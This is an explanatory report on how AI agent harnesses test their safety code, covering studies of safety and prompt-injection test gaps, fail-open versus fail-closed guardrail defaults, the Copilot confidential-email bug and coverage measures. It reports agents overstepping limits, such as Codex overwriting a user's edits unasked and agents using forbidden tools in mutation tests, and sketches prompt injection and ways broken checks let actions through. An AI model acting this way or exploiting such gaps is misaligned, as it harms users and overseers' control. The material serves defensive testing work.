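Coverage can't show whether a project has any tests aimed at safety. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for such tests in 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars. They read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded what the agent could do and which safeguards and kinds of tests it had. They didn't run anything, so their counts show only that a safeguard or test exists, not whether it works.

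| Kind of test | Projects that have it | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests aimed at security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and similar | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection and other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

At least 42 projects, then, have conventional tests but no safety tests. This comparison is not quite fair to safety code, because a project needs only one conventional test to count, and that test can concern anything from a settings page to a file parser. A project with a single safety test also counts the same as one with hundreds, so the figures show how many developers have written any safety tests, but not how much of the safety code those tests cover.

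Between a third and just over two fifths of the projects with an approval or authorization control have no tests aimed at security or safety. At least 143 projects have such a control. These controls include prompts asking the user for permission and access tokens that protect an agent's interfaces. Only 95 projects have safety tests, so even if all 95 are among the 143, at least 48 projects have a control but no safety tests. The number can't be more than 62, because only 62 projects lack safety tests.

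The number of projects with an untested approval control could be higher, because a project's safety tests may cover something else, such as the sandbox. It could be lower if the reviewers classed some tests of approval as conventional. Dai and colleagues read far more projects than anyone could run, but they had to sort many borderline cases. They found material with automated searches and language-model summaries, then checked it by hand. Their categories changed as they worked, so they didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed.

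Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, is one of the projects with better safety tests. Some of its tests check that it can't open forbidden sites. One of these covers the trick of putting a user name before the real domain in a web address, which could lead a careless check to mistake the user name for the site. Other tests check that the agent removes password fields from the copy of the page it works with and filters secrets from the results of its actions.

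Browser Use could still leak secrets in another way. It can save a history of the agent's actions to a file, after replacing any secrets with a label. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator and used it to find that secrets in a list inside another list stayed in the file, because the redaction code handled text and simple lists but skipped the inner list. Browser Use has more safety tests than most projects, but none had covered this case. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

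This problem of several routes to the same action is probably widespread. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects in which an action that the agent checks during an interactive session might also be reachable another way, such as through an automatic mode or a run without a user present. They present these as candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Testing the approval prompt in interactive mode doesn't show whether the same command would need approval in automatic mode. The researchers recommend giving each risky route a test that fails if someone removes that route's safeguard.

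### How rare are adversarial tests?

Adversarial tests, the smallest category, simulate attacks on an agent. Most of them concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message in the hope that an agent will follow them. For example, a page that an agent is asked to summarise might contain instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. Only 8 of the 157 projects had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) or similar attacks.

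The eight include Hermes, which has tests of this kind for scheduled tasks and for the add-on skills it comes with. Another, oh-my-claudecode, passes instructions and files to subordinate agents. Its tests check that a fixed set of instructions always comes first, and that the program rejects file names that contain line breaks or point to other folders. These tests need no live model and are as easy to write as tests of any other function, so effort alone doesn't explain why so few projects have them.

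The paper also reports that 97.8% of affected projects lack prompt-injection or adversarial tests, but it doesn't state how many projects were affected. The figure fits 44 out of 45, and the reviewers found a route from untrusted text to a later action or disclosure in 45 projects. The paper reports that 39.7% of affected projects lack security and safety tests, which fits 62 out of 156. The 156 are presumably the projects whose agents can send data or trigger actions over a network, since no other category is that size. Measured against all 157 projects, the shares would be 94.9% and 39.5%. The choice of denominator hardly changes the results, but 97.8% is not a share of all the agents in the study.

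If 44 of the 45 projects that the reviewers thought were exposed to untrusted text really lack adversarial tests, then, oddly, seven of the eight projects that have such tests are outside that group. The reviewers also found 119 projects in which browser automation could reach signed-in sessions, pages or downloads, and an agent that browses the web will constantly read text written by strangers. So 45 looks like a considerable undercount of the projects that need these tests.

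The count of eight may also be too low. Dai and colleagues used fixed rules to decide whether a project had each kind of test, and such rules can miss a test with an unremarkable name. They list Browser Use among the projects without adversarial tests, even though it has a test for the disguised web address, which would ordinarily count as an attacker's trick. Some developers may also attack their agents in private, or leave that testing to the company that supplies the model. But the true number would have to be several times higher for adversarial tests to be nearly as common as safety tests in general.

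### Prompts and negative tests

Hasan and colleagues studied the tests in 39 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and 439 applications built with them. Together these projects contain almost 127,000 test functions. The researchers sampled 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and classified each by the technique it used and the part of the agent it tested.

In each group, only about 1% of the tests (roughly four) targeted prompts, the written instructions that the harness sends to the model. Many safety rules exist only as sentences in a prompt. For example, a developer might tell an agent never to email anyone outside the company but add no code to enforce this. If someone later deletes that sentence while tidying up the prompt, the agent loses the rule and no test fails.

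A developer could guard against this with an ordinary test that builds the prompt and checks for the sentence, as oh-my-claudecode does with its fixed instructions. Checking whether a model obeys the rule requires an evaluation. Developers often keep evaluations apart from their tests, and the sample included only functions that follow Python's usual naming convention for tests. Nearly half of the projects in the study by Dai and colleagues contained some kind of evaluation or benchmark. Few unit tests protect prompts, as the 1% figure shows, but developers may still check how their prompts perform in other ways.

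The results for negative tests are more encouraging. A negative test checks that a program rejects bad input or handles an error properly. In the sample, 27.4% of framework tests and 22.9% of application tests were negative, although another table in the same study gives 24.4% for frameworks. Marcilio and Furia found that 13% of tests in Java projects deliberately cause an exception. The definitions differ, since a program can reject bad input without raising an exception, but nothing here suggests that agent developers test only the cases where everything goes well.

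Hasan and colleagues divided agents into 13 components, but none consists of guardrails alone, so their breakdown doesn't show how many of these tests concern guardrails. They put guardrails in a component called "Constitutive Entity", together with hosting, configuration, rate limits, timeouts, limits on simultaneous actions, and security controls such as logins. Code that validates a model's output can also fall under the component for tools and other resources.

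"Constitutive Entity" was one of the four most tested components in both frameworks and applications. Guardrails may have plenty of tests, or developers may write many tests for configuration files and few for anything else in the group. The study reports that negative tests are common for this component and that adversarial fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of hostile inputs, is rare. This agrees with the other two studies, but it doesn't show how much testing guardrails in particular receive.

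The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When two of the researchers first labelled what each test was testing, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement. A third researcher resolved the conflicts, which raised the figure to 0.87, and one of the researchers then labelled the remaining tests alone. The purpose of a test is often unclear even to an experienced reader, so small differences between components shouldn't carry much weight.

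The sample of applications also draws heavily on a few projects. Ten of the 439 projects contain about 70% of all the test functions. The researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so around 270 of the 382 application tests probably come from those ten. The results therefore describe the typical test better than the typical project.

### Which safety code has the fewest tests?

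The three studies don't support the idea that developers generally test safety code less than the rest of an agent. The measured policy guards had better coverage than any other kind of decision, and about three fifths of projects have at least some tests aimed at safety. But developers test error recovery much less thoroughly than guards, and tests in which somebody attacks the agent are rare.

Rare use therefore seems a less likely reason for the lack of tests in safety code. An agent must choose its next step in every session, yet tests fully exercised only 14% of these orchestration decisions. Policy denials are rare in normal use, and their tests are comparatively good. The effort of setting up the situation seems to matter more. A mock can return "deny" in one line, whereas testing an orchestration decision may require a believable history of earlier steps, several cooperating components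 and the right stored data. Recovery from a failure halfway through a task is hard to test for the same reason.

Adversarial tests fit this explanation less well. A file with a hidden instruction is easy to create, and a test with a scripted model can check that the harness still asks for approval when the model follows that instruction. But the developer has to think like an attacker and decide what the program should do in a situation that no feature request covers. It is also hard to know when to stop adding tests, because attackers will keep inventing new tricks. These explanations are guesses, because none of the studies asked developers why they hadn't written the tests.

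All three studies favour projects whose developers take testing seriously. Xiong and colleagues needed popular agents whose tests they could run. Of the 1,144 applications that passed Hasan and colleagues' other filters, only 439 had at least two recognisable test files. The other 705 may have had a few tests under other names, but many probably had almost none. In a typical small project, the safety code and the main path may well be equally untested.

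The popular projects also change quickly. Dai and colleagues examined copies of the code from May 2026, and Hasan and colleagues began their search for frameworks in June 2025. A project that had no prompt-injection tests then may have added them since. Neither study followed projects over time, so neither can show whether the gaps are closing.

A public repository also doesn't show how an agent is set up when it's deployed. A company that deploys an open-source agent may add its own permission rules and tests, which outsiders never see, or it may switch off safeguards that the original developers tested carefully. *Characterizing Agents in Production*, based on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A study of repositories can't measure how much protection that supervision adds.

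## What happens when a safety path fails in use?

Tests cover situations that a developer thought of and set up. In real use, a classifier may stop responding, someone may misspell a setting, or a request for approval may arrive while everyone is asleep. The harness must then either let an unreviewed action through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). Each choice causes different damage, and companies disagree about which should be the default. Neither default helps when a safeguard fails without any sign of trouble, which can also happen.

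### When a check gives no verdict

The table lists six ways a check can end without a usable verdict, and what each policy then does.

| Problem | If the harness fails open | If the harness fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't answer in time | The action runs unchecked after the wait | The action stops, and the agent can try again later |
| The checking code raises an exception | The action runs, perhaps with only a line in a log | The action stops, and sometimes the whole session with it |
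| The harness can't read the verdict | A garbled "block" counts as permission | A garbled "allow" counts as a block |
| The input is too long for the classifier | The longest sessions get no check | The longest sessions can't continue until they become shorter |
| The guardrail's settings are missing or wrong | The guardrail is off for every action until someone notices | Every action that needs the check stops, so someone notices quickly |
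| Nobody answers a request for approval | Silence counts as a yes when the time runs out | The task waits, or goes on without the action |

Developers don't always choose between these outcomes deliberately. Suppose a developer wraps a check in a handler that only writes a log message, like the handlers behind a quarter of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. After an error, the program continues to the next line, and what that line does determines whether the check fails open or closed.

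Developers can make unreadable verdicts rarer by accepting more kinds of answer. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* describes an example from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. A component asked a model for YES or NO, but the model sometimes answered in other words, so the developers loosened the code to accept replies like "Not relevant (NO)". That works well for a question about relevance, but a guardrail needs more care because a reply such as "I can't say YES to this" contains the word YES. A parser that is too loose can read such a refusal as permission without raising an error, whereas the harness can at least detect the failures that an overly strict parser causes.

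A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier also judges requests to connect to the network. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, the harness denies the connection, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The harness keeps denying the connection until new content enters the conversation or until it shortens the conversation enough through compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary.

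Unlike the other cases, an unanswered approval request involves no broken software. Failing closed usually loses only time, but an agent that asks for approval at seven in the evening can lose a whole night of working time.

### What each choice costs

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, and the classifier fails to return a verdict on 0.1% of them. If the harness fails open, 1,000 calls a day run without a check. If it fails closed, it stops those 1,000 calls, most of which are harmless.

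The harm from unchecked calls depends on how many of them are dangerous. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, there are 100 dangerous calls a day. If the classifier's failures occur at random, they affect 0.1% of these, or one every ten days.

A working classifier makes far more mistakes than that. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real oversteps and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At those rates, a classifier in this example would miss about 17 dangerous calls a day and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones. Failing open would hardly make the company less safe, and failing closed would increase needless blocks by about a quarter.

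Safety checks are probably more likely to fail when an agent is about to do something dangerous. Checks tend to break on inputs that their developers didn't anticipate, such as very long sessions or oddly formed tool requests, and an agent about to do something dangerous may well be in an unusual situation. The danger itself can also cause the failure, as when a separate safety check refuses the request that auto mode sends to its classifier.

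Suppose the classifier still fails on 1,000 calls a day, but 20 of these are among the 100 dangerous ones. If the harness fails open, all 20 run. The classifier judges the other 80 and misses about 14, so about 34 dangerous calls run each day. If the harness fails closed, only about 14 run. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, so a team that monitors only that figure can't tell this situation from the harmless one. Failing open also lets anyone who finds an input that breaks the check get past it.

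These figures are invented, apart from the two from Anthropic. Nobody has published how strongly classifier failures correlate with dangerous actions. A company could estimate this from its own records by having people judge a sample of the actions on which the classifier failed. If dangerous actions are no more common in that sample than among other actions, failing open adds little risk.

Failures can also cluster in time. An average failure rate of 0.1% over a month could come from a single 43-minute outage of the classifier. During those 43 minutes, a harness that fails open checks nothing, and one that fails closed stops every agent in the company. When the classifier comes back, all the stopped agents may retry at once and overload it, as Google's restarting servers overloaded their database in June 2025.

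### What products do by default

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which screens the inputs and outputs of applications and agents, fails open by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of a guardrail with an invalid model name. The library reports that the guardrail did not detect a problem, and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict alternative, which raises an exception, "Fail-Secure Mode". Makers of electric door locks use the same terms. A fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out, and a fail-secure lock stays shut.

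The invalid model name shows the weakness of this default. A busy classifier may fail on one call in a thousand, but a guardrail with a misspelt model name fails on every call. In the default mode, a typo can therefore switch off a guardrail while the application seems to work. A test with a mock wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the mock returns its preset answer whatever name is in the settings. In the strict mode, the first real message would cause an exception, and the developer would probably correct the spelling before release.

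Mend, a software security company, has a guardrails library with the same default and the same name for the setting. The library's results include a field that shows whether a guardrail failed to run. In its *error handling* documentation, Mend advises developers to check that field if their application needs to react to the failure. Each developer therefore has to write and test the code that checks it.

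Microsoft made a similar choice for Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* in 2024, a request still completes if the content filter is down or too slow. The reply has the usual success code and contains the model's unfiltered text, along with an error object that reads "The contents are not filtered". A program that checks only the success code would treat it as an ordinary reply. Microsoft's *content filter* guidance recommends checking that the filter's results contain no error object.

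There are good arguments for failing open when a guardrail screens text. Nearly all messages to a shop's customer-service assistant are harmless, and if the filter failed closed, a short filter outage would take down the whole service. The model's training still makes it refuse many bad requests while the filter is down. The people who write a general-purpose library also can't know what each application does, and many developers would stop using a library that kept breaking their product. These arguments are weaker for a filter that removes personal data, since a company can't take back an address it has shown to a stranger.

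Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Code, where the check protects files and servers. This seems clearly better for a coding agent, because losing work is worse than a short wait.

Failing closed can hide problems too. When the classifier blocks an action normally, Anthropic's harness notifies the user and adds the action to a list from which the user can approve it by hand. When there is no readable verdict, the harness denies the action but does neither. After repeated blocks, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, but a denial doesn't count as one of those blocks if a separate safety check refused the classifier's request. Users may therefore find a broken check harder to notice than a strict one.

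Anthropic's harness also has a rule for when a user asks for auto mode but it isn't available, for example because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off. The session then starts in Manual mode, in which the user approves most edits and commands. If a user changes the permission mode while the classifier is still judging an action, the harness discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have used the classifier for that action. It then asks the user, or denies the action if the new mode allows only pre-approved tools. Each of these rules needs a test, and the one for mode changes is easy to overlook because it depends on timing.

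A guardrails library from Mozilla.ai also fails closed. Its *gpt oss safeguard* page covers an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether content breaks a policy. If the model's reply contains no readable verdict, the library marks the content as not valid and adds a field recording the parsing failure. This is a good design because the harness can block the content whether the model detected a violation or the check failed, and the team can still count the two separately.

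These products do different jobs, so their defaults aren't direct alternatives, and a single agent may need both. It could reasonably read a public web page when the classifier is down, but not transfer money. The developer would then have to group actions by how much harm they could do and write at least one test for each group, because a single setting would no longer describe how the whole harness behaves.

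### Stopping without causing harm

Stopping can be unsafe. A robot arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing, and a program that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. A system that fails closed therefore needs exceptions, which its designer has to choose before anything goes wrong.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes such a design for robots that take instructions from a language model. A person first approves a mission, which specifies what the robot may do, with which objects, where and until when. The person's digital signature protects the mission from later changes. The model then proposes actions, and a program called the authorization gate checks each one against the mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot performs an action only if both gates accept it.

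The authorization gate fails closed for ordinary actions. It rejects an action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing, or the gate's information about the robot's surroundings is out of date. It also rejects an action if the program that compares the action with the mission raises an exception or the gate can't consult its register of active missions. The gate gives a reason for each rejection and may request clarification or a newly signed mission.

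A robot can have a short list of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use them. The list works because each action reduces danger in nearly any situation where its conditions hold. A similar list for a coding agent might include saving a record of unfinished work and notifying the user.

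Chepuri and Srivastava also consider what happens if the gate itself crashes. The robot's controller must not carry out the model's proposal just because the gate has stopped responding. They recommend building the system so that no command can reach the motors without passing through the gate. A crash then stops ordinary actions even if nobody has written a handler for it, which is safer than relying on an error handler that may have its own bugs.

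But the evidence for the failure policy is thin. Chepuri and Srivastava report that all sixteen of their unit tests passed, covering signatures, reused permissions, robot identity, required conditions, the sources of instructions, approvals and the audit log. They list no test of a broken register or a crashed gate. In their experiments with two language models, the gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions, but those experiments tested a working gate.

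In an early experiment, the gate let the robot return to its base when it shouldn't have. The robot was supposed to return only when its battery was low, but the researchers had left that condition out of the mission's policy. Failing closed didn't help, because the gate had worked correctly and produced a clear verdict. The researchers added the condition, replayed the recorded action and confirmed that the gate now rejected it. Replaying a real failure like this produces a good test with little work.

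*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course for agents that manage mobile-phone networks. The agent changes a setting only if several conditions hold, including limits on the predicted risk, the uncertainty and the number of cells (areas served by a base station) affected. It can also try out changes in a digital twin, a simulation of the network. If the twin fails or no longer matches the real network closely enough, the agent keeps working without it under more conservative safeguards.

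This only works if the remaining safeguards don't depend on the one that failed. Claude Code's return to Manual mode follows the same idea, with a person replacing the classifier. But every fallback is itself a safety path that rarely runs, so a team that adds one has more code to test than a team whose agent stops when a safeguard fails.

### A policy that failed without an error

The clearest recent case of a safeguard failing in the code around a model comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. Organisations can label items as confidential and set up a data loss prevention policy that is supposed to keep Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot processed some confidential emails despite such a policy.

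Microsoft attributed the problem to "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Items in other folders seemed unaffected. The published cause did not involve the language model, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that the organisations had applied the labels and configured the policies correctly.

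Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still distributing a fix on 10 February. The fault therefore lasted about three weeks for some customers. It may have lasted much longer, since Microsoft didn't say when it began. The company expected to finish distributing the fix by 24 February.

The bug probably didn't show anyone information they weren't already authorised to see. Microsoft said so in a statement reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, and the sent emails and drafts involved were users' own. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent emails presumably included whole threads, with messages from other people. Organisations had also set up the policy to keep this material out of Copilot, whoever was asking.

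Office 365 for IT Pros argues that Sent Items should have been an easy place to test the policy, since confidential messages end up there. The site's writer labelled a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft had already repaired the writer's system by then, but the same short test would presumably have exposed the fault a few weeks earlier.

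A missing test is therefore the most likely explanation, but Microsoft may have had a test that used different conditions from those in which the fault appeared, or someone may have overlooked a failing result. Microsoft also hasn't explained whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change. A test written for the original release could have caught a fault introduced later, but only if Microsoft ran the test again after the change.

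This failure resembles the one in Browser Use, which left secrets in its saved history. In both products, the protection worked in the usual places and failed in places that the code treated differently. A team could reduce this risk by running the same test in every folder, instead of writing one test for the whole policy. Failing closed would probably not have helped, because a harness can stop an action after a failed check only if it detects the failure.

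### Bugs between the model and the harness

A single incident can't show how such failures usually happen. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, by Chen and colleagues, studies 255 bug reports from four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, and the toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. They chose bugs that appear only when the model behaves in a particular way, which may be reasonable, and the harness handles that behaviour badly.

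The researchers started with 32,373 reports and used automatic filters to keep those that described a bug, involved a call to a model and had attracted enough discussion. Two of them then sorted the remaining 3,037 by hand, spending about 150 hours each. The table shows what users experienced in the 255 cases.

| What the user experienced | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result with no warning | 108 | 42% |
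| A crash, or a session that couldn't continue | 71 | 28% |
| An error message instead of an answer | 34 | 13% |
| An agent that kept repeating the same step | 33 | 13% |
| A session that hung | 9 | 4% |

Most of these bugs had nothing to do with safety code, and the study doesn't count safety bugs separately. But a harness reads a classifier's verdict much as it reads any other model output, so similar mistakes are likely. In 49 of the reports, the model's reply didn't match the format the harness expected, which caused a crash in 21 cases and a wrong result without warning in 19. A crash at least stops the program from acting on a reply it couldn't read.

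The same mistake by a model can have different results in different harnesses. When a model called a tool with an unusable value, LangChain usually passed the exception on and crashed. CrewAI often showed the user a raw error message. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 reports of this kind describe an agent stuck in a loop. Returning the error is a sensible way to recover, but the harness then needs to limit the number of attempts, and that limit is another safety path.

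One report describes a Codex session that hung after a command exceeded its time limit. The harness stopped the command's main process, but another process that the command had started kept running and held the output channel open. The harness then waited for the output to end, which never happened. The time limit had worked, but the code that cleaned up after it was incomplete. A test in which a mock reports a timeout would have passed. To find this bug, a developer would need a test command that starts a second process and leaves it running.

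In another report, Codex had edited several files when the harness compacted the conversation into a summary that left out the edits. Codex then behaved as if it had just started, made a new plan and waited for the user.

Claude Code's classifier applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it reads them from the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing the limit. The classifier would then return a readable "allow", and nothing would alert the user to the mistake. For anything that needs a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a permission rule, which the harness stores separately from the conversation.

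Developers and users also disagree about where to fix these problems. A Codex user reported that the agent had overwritten their changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check whether the file had changed before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and wrote, "This needs to be addressed at the model level."

That view is common when a model ignores an instruction, which happened in 67 of the 255 reports. Developers blamed the model in 22 of these cases and merged a change to the harness in 11. Most of the others had no clear outcome. The developers may often be right to blame the model, since a harness can't enforce every instruction. But switching to a better model doesn't add a test that fails if the problem returns, and a later model may behave differently. For something as simple as overwriting a file, a check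 in the harness would be much easier to test than the model's behavior, if the team can make the check work.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

To calculate how often a safety path fails, you need to know how many times it ran and how many of those runs went wrong. Public incidents provide neither. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations the Copilot fault affected or how often Copilot handled a confidential email correctly. Microsoft 365 Copilot has about 15 million paid seats, but that doesn't show how often the safety path ran, because many of those users may never have asked about a labelled email in either folder.

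The 255 bugs in the study of bug reports make up 8.4% of the 3,037 reports that the researchers read by hand. This is a share of much-discussed bug reports, so it doesn't measure how often sessions or actions fail. A project with millions of successful sessions could produce the same percentage as a project with a few hundred. The figure also doesn't allow a fair comparison between the four projects, because the researchers required more discussion for some than for others.

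Users are also much less likely to notice a guardrail that fails open than one that stops their work. Public reports therefore make software that fails closed look less reliable than it is, and software that fails open look more reliable. Failures that gave wrong results without warning were the largest group in the study, at 42%, and their true share is probably higher because they are the hardest to notice.

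Chen and colleagues note that many popular agents, including Claude Code, have closed source code or no public record of bugs and repairs. The makers of these agents could calculate failure rates from their own logs, but only if the harness records a failed check differently from a check that found nothing wrong. The separate fields in the Mend and Mozilla.ai libraries allow this distinction.

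## How can the test coverage of safety code be measured?

A team can measure how well it tests its safety code, even though public incidents can't show how often that code fails. Most teams use a coverage report, which gives one percentage for a whole program. In most agents, safety code is too small a part of the program to affect that percentage much.

### Counting safety code separately

Suppose a harness has 10,000 branches, of which 200 belong to safety code. Its tests cover 80% of the other 9,800 branches but only 45% of the safety branches, so total coverage is 79.3%. If the team writes tests for every remaining safety branch, the total rises by 1.1 points, to 80.4%. If somebody deletes all the safety tests instead, the total falls by 0.9 points, to 78.4%. A week of ordinary work on unrelated code, such as a settings page, could change the total by as much in either direction.

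A team can make the gap visible with a four-step procedure:

1. List every action the harness is supposed to control, such as deleting a file or spending money, and every route by which the agent can reach it.
2. Tag the code that decides whether each action may go ahead, including the code that runs when a check breaks.
3. Report coverage for the tagged and untagged code separately, with counts as well as percentages.
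4. Track the difference between the two from release to release.

In the example, the difference is 35 points. The difference alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when the tests for the rest of the code get worse.

Some teams may prefer a single score that falls when coverage is uneven. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. The framework combines five kinds of coverage in a geometric mean, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. The geometric mean of 45% and 80% is 60%, which is harder to overlook than 79.3%. But a single score still doesn't show which part is badly tested, so separate figures seem better.

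Researchers have reported coverage separately for other kinds of code. Lima and colleagues could find exception-handling code by its keywords, and Xiong and colleagues could trace LLM-dependent code forward from each call to a model. But safety code has no keyword and no single starting point. A tool could work backwards from each protected action and mark every decision that affects whether the action runs, but in an agent it would mark most of the harness.

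People have to do much of the work of tagging which branches are safety code, and this is easiest if the guards have their own files. One workable rule is to tag a branch if a mistake in it could let a protected action run without permission. Two people can tag the same sample of branches independently to check whether the rule is clear enough.

The list of actions should come before the tags because it can show that an action has no guard at all. Coverage can't show this because it counts only code that exists. Google's new quota checks, for example, had no handler for blank fields, so even 100% coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem.

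The list can also have gaps, and an outside checklist helps to find them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) compared a project's checks, which had accumulated through incidents and reviews, with security concerns identified by people outside the project. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. A percentage calculated from the project's own code would not have revealed the other 15.

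### Exits and inserted faults

The guarded tool call described earlier has six exits. Suppose its developer has written three tests. In the first, the classifier allows the action and the tool runs. In the second, the classifier blocks the action and the tool doesn't run. In the third, the classifier returns "ask", a person approves the action, and the tool runs.

These tests run about three quarters of the function's lines and take six of the eight outcomes of its "if" statements, so branch coverage is 75%. But they reach only three of the six exits, missing the ones for a failed classifier, an unreadable verdict, and a person who denies the request or doesn't answer. A branch count can leave out the exit for a failed classifier because it isn't an outcome of any "if" statement.

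To find out what the tests would detect, the developer can insert five faults, one at a time. Each would make the harness unsafe.

| Inserted fault | What happens in the three tests | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the check, so every action runs | The "blocked" test fails because the tool runs | Yes |
| The code inverts the verdict, so "allow" stops the action and "block" runs it | The "allowed" and "blocked" tests both fail | Yes |
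| A timeout counts as "allow" | No test causes a timeout | No |
| An unreadable verdict counts as "allow" | No test supplies one | No |
| Silence counts as approval | No test leaves a request unanswered | No |

The tests catch two of the five faults. A developer who adds one test for each missing exit will reach all six exits but may still catch only four faults. Denial and silence share an exit, so if the new test for that exit uses the answer "no", it will pass even when the harness treats silence as a yes. Catching that fault requires a seventh test in which nobody answers.

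The result also depends on what the tests assert. If the "blocked" test checked only that the function returned without crashing, no test would fail when the check was deleted. The score would fall to one in five, with no change in coverage.

General mutation tools make small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another, so they wouldn't necessarily produce these five faults. Measuring how well safety code is tested requires faults that resemble real failures. Lima and colleagues based their seven kinds of exception-handling fault on real bugs. A team that builds agents could start by basing faults on its own incidents.

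### Safety faults in agent workflows

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied safety-specific faults to systems in which several agents share a set of tools. In one example, an airline's customer-service system, the agent that answers common questions may look up answers but must not change a passenger's seat. They made 1,084 faulty versions of ten such systems and tested them with a live model, running each test three times and taking the majority result.

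In 177 of these versions, the fault could lead an agent to use a tool that the original system forbade. A set of tests resembling a developer's quick checks caught 56% of these safety faults. Tests of whether the agents completed their tasks caught 50%, and a random selection of tests caught 40%. A fourth set, with a test for every rule, caught all of them, but only because the researchers excluded any fault that no test in that set could expose.

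The quick checks detected 97% of the faults that took a permitted tool away from an agent, but only 62% of those that gave an agent a forbidden tool. When an agent loses a tool, an ordinary test fails because the agent can no longer do something a user asked for, whereas an agent with an extra tool can still do everything it could before.

Some of the study's low scores, 19% to 28%, are for faults that removed an explicit ban on a tool. The agent still couldn't use the tool, because the fault didn't add it to the agent's list of allowed tools. The paper's introduction describes such a change as granting the forbidden action, but its definition of the fault rules this out. The low scores therefore show that one of two protections could disappear without most of the tests detecting it, not that dangerous calls went undetected. The missing protection would matter if the other one later failed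 too.

The three weaker sets of tests were the researchers' imitations of common practice, so real developers' tests might do better or worse. These sets also tested permissions through a live model, so they caught a safety fault only when the model tried to use the forbidden tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that all three sets would score zero with a model that never did so. Such tests therefore become worse at finding broken guards as models become better behaved. A scripted model that always attempts the forbidden call avoids this problem.

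### Guards with several conditions

Each "if" in the guarded tool call checks a single condition, but many real guards combine several. Suppose the developer adds a shortcut that lets the harness run a command without consulting the classifier if the command is on an approved list, the files are inside the project folder, and the session isn't in read-only mode.

Two tests give this shortcut full branch coverage, one in which all three conditions hold and one in which none does. But if someone later deletes any one of the conditions, both tests still pass, because the two remaining conditions prevent the shortcut in the second test.

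Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter measure that deals with this. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The shortcut needs four tests to meet this standard.

| Test | On the approved list? | Inside the project? | Not read-only? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run at once |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Consult the classifier |
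| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Consult the classifier |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Consult the classifier |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, so each fails if that condition is removed from the guard. A guard with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

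Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from aviation. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports that the standard DO-178B requires it for the most critical software in an aircraft. Few teams would want to apply it to a whole agent, but a few hundred safety branches are much more realistic.

MC/DC can't show that a condition is missing from the code. For example, tests could have achieved full MC/DC on the robot policy in Chepuri and Srivastava's experiment without revealing that it lacked a low-battery condition.

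### Routes to the same action

Route coverage is the percentage of routes to an action where a test checks the guard. Suppose an agent can delete a file through its file tool, a shell command, a plugin or a scheduled task. If every test uses the file tool, route coverage is 25%, even if the tests reach all six exits and satisfy MC/DC.

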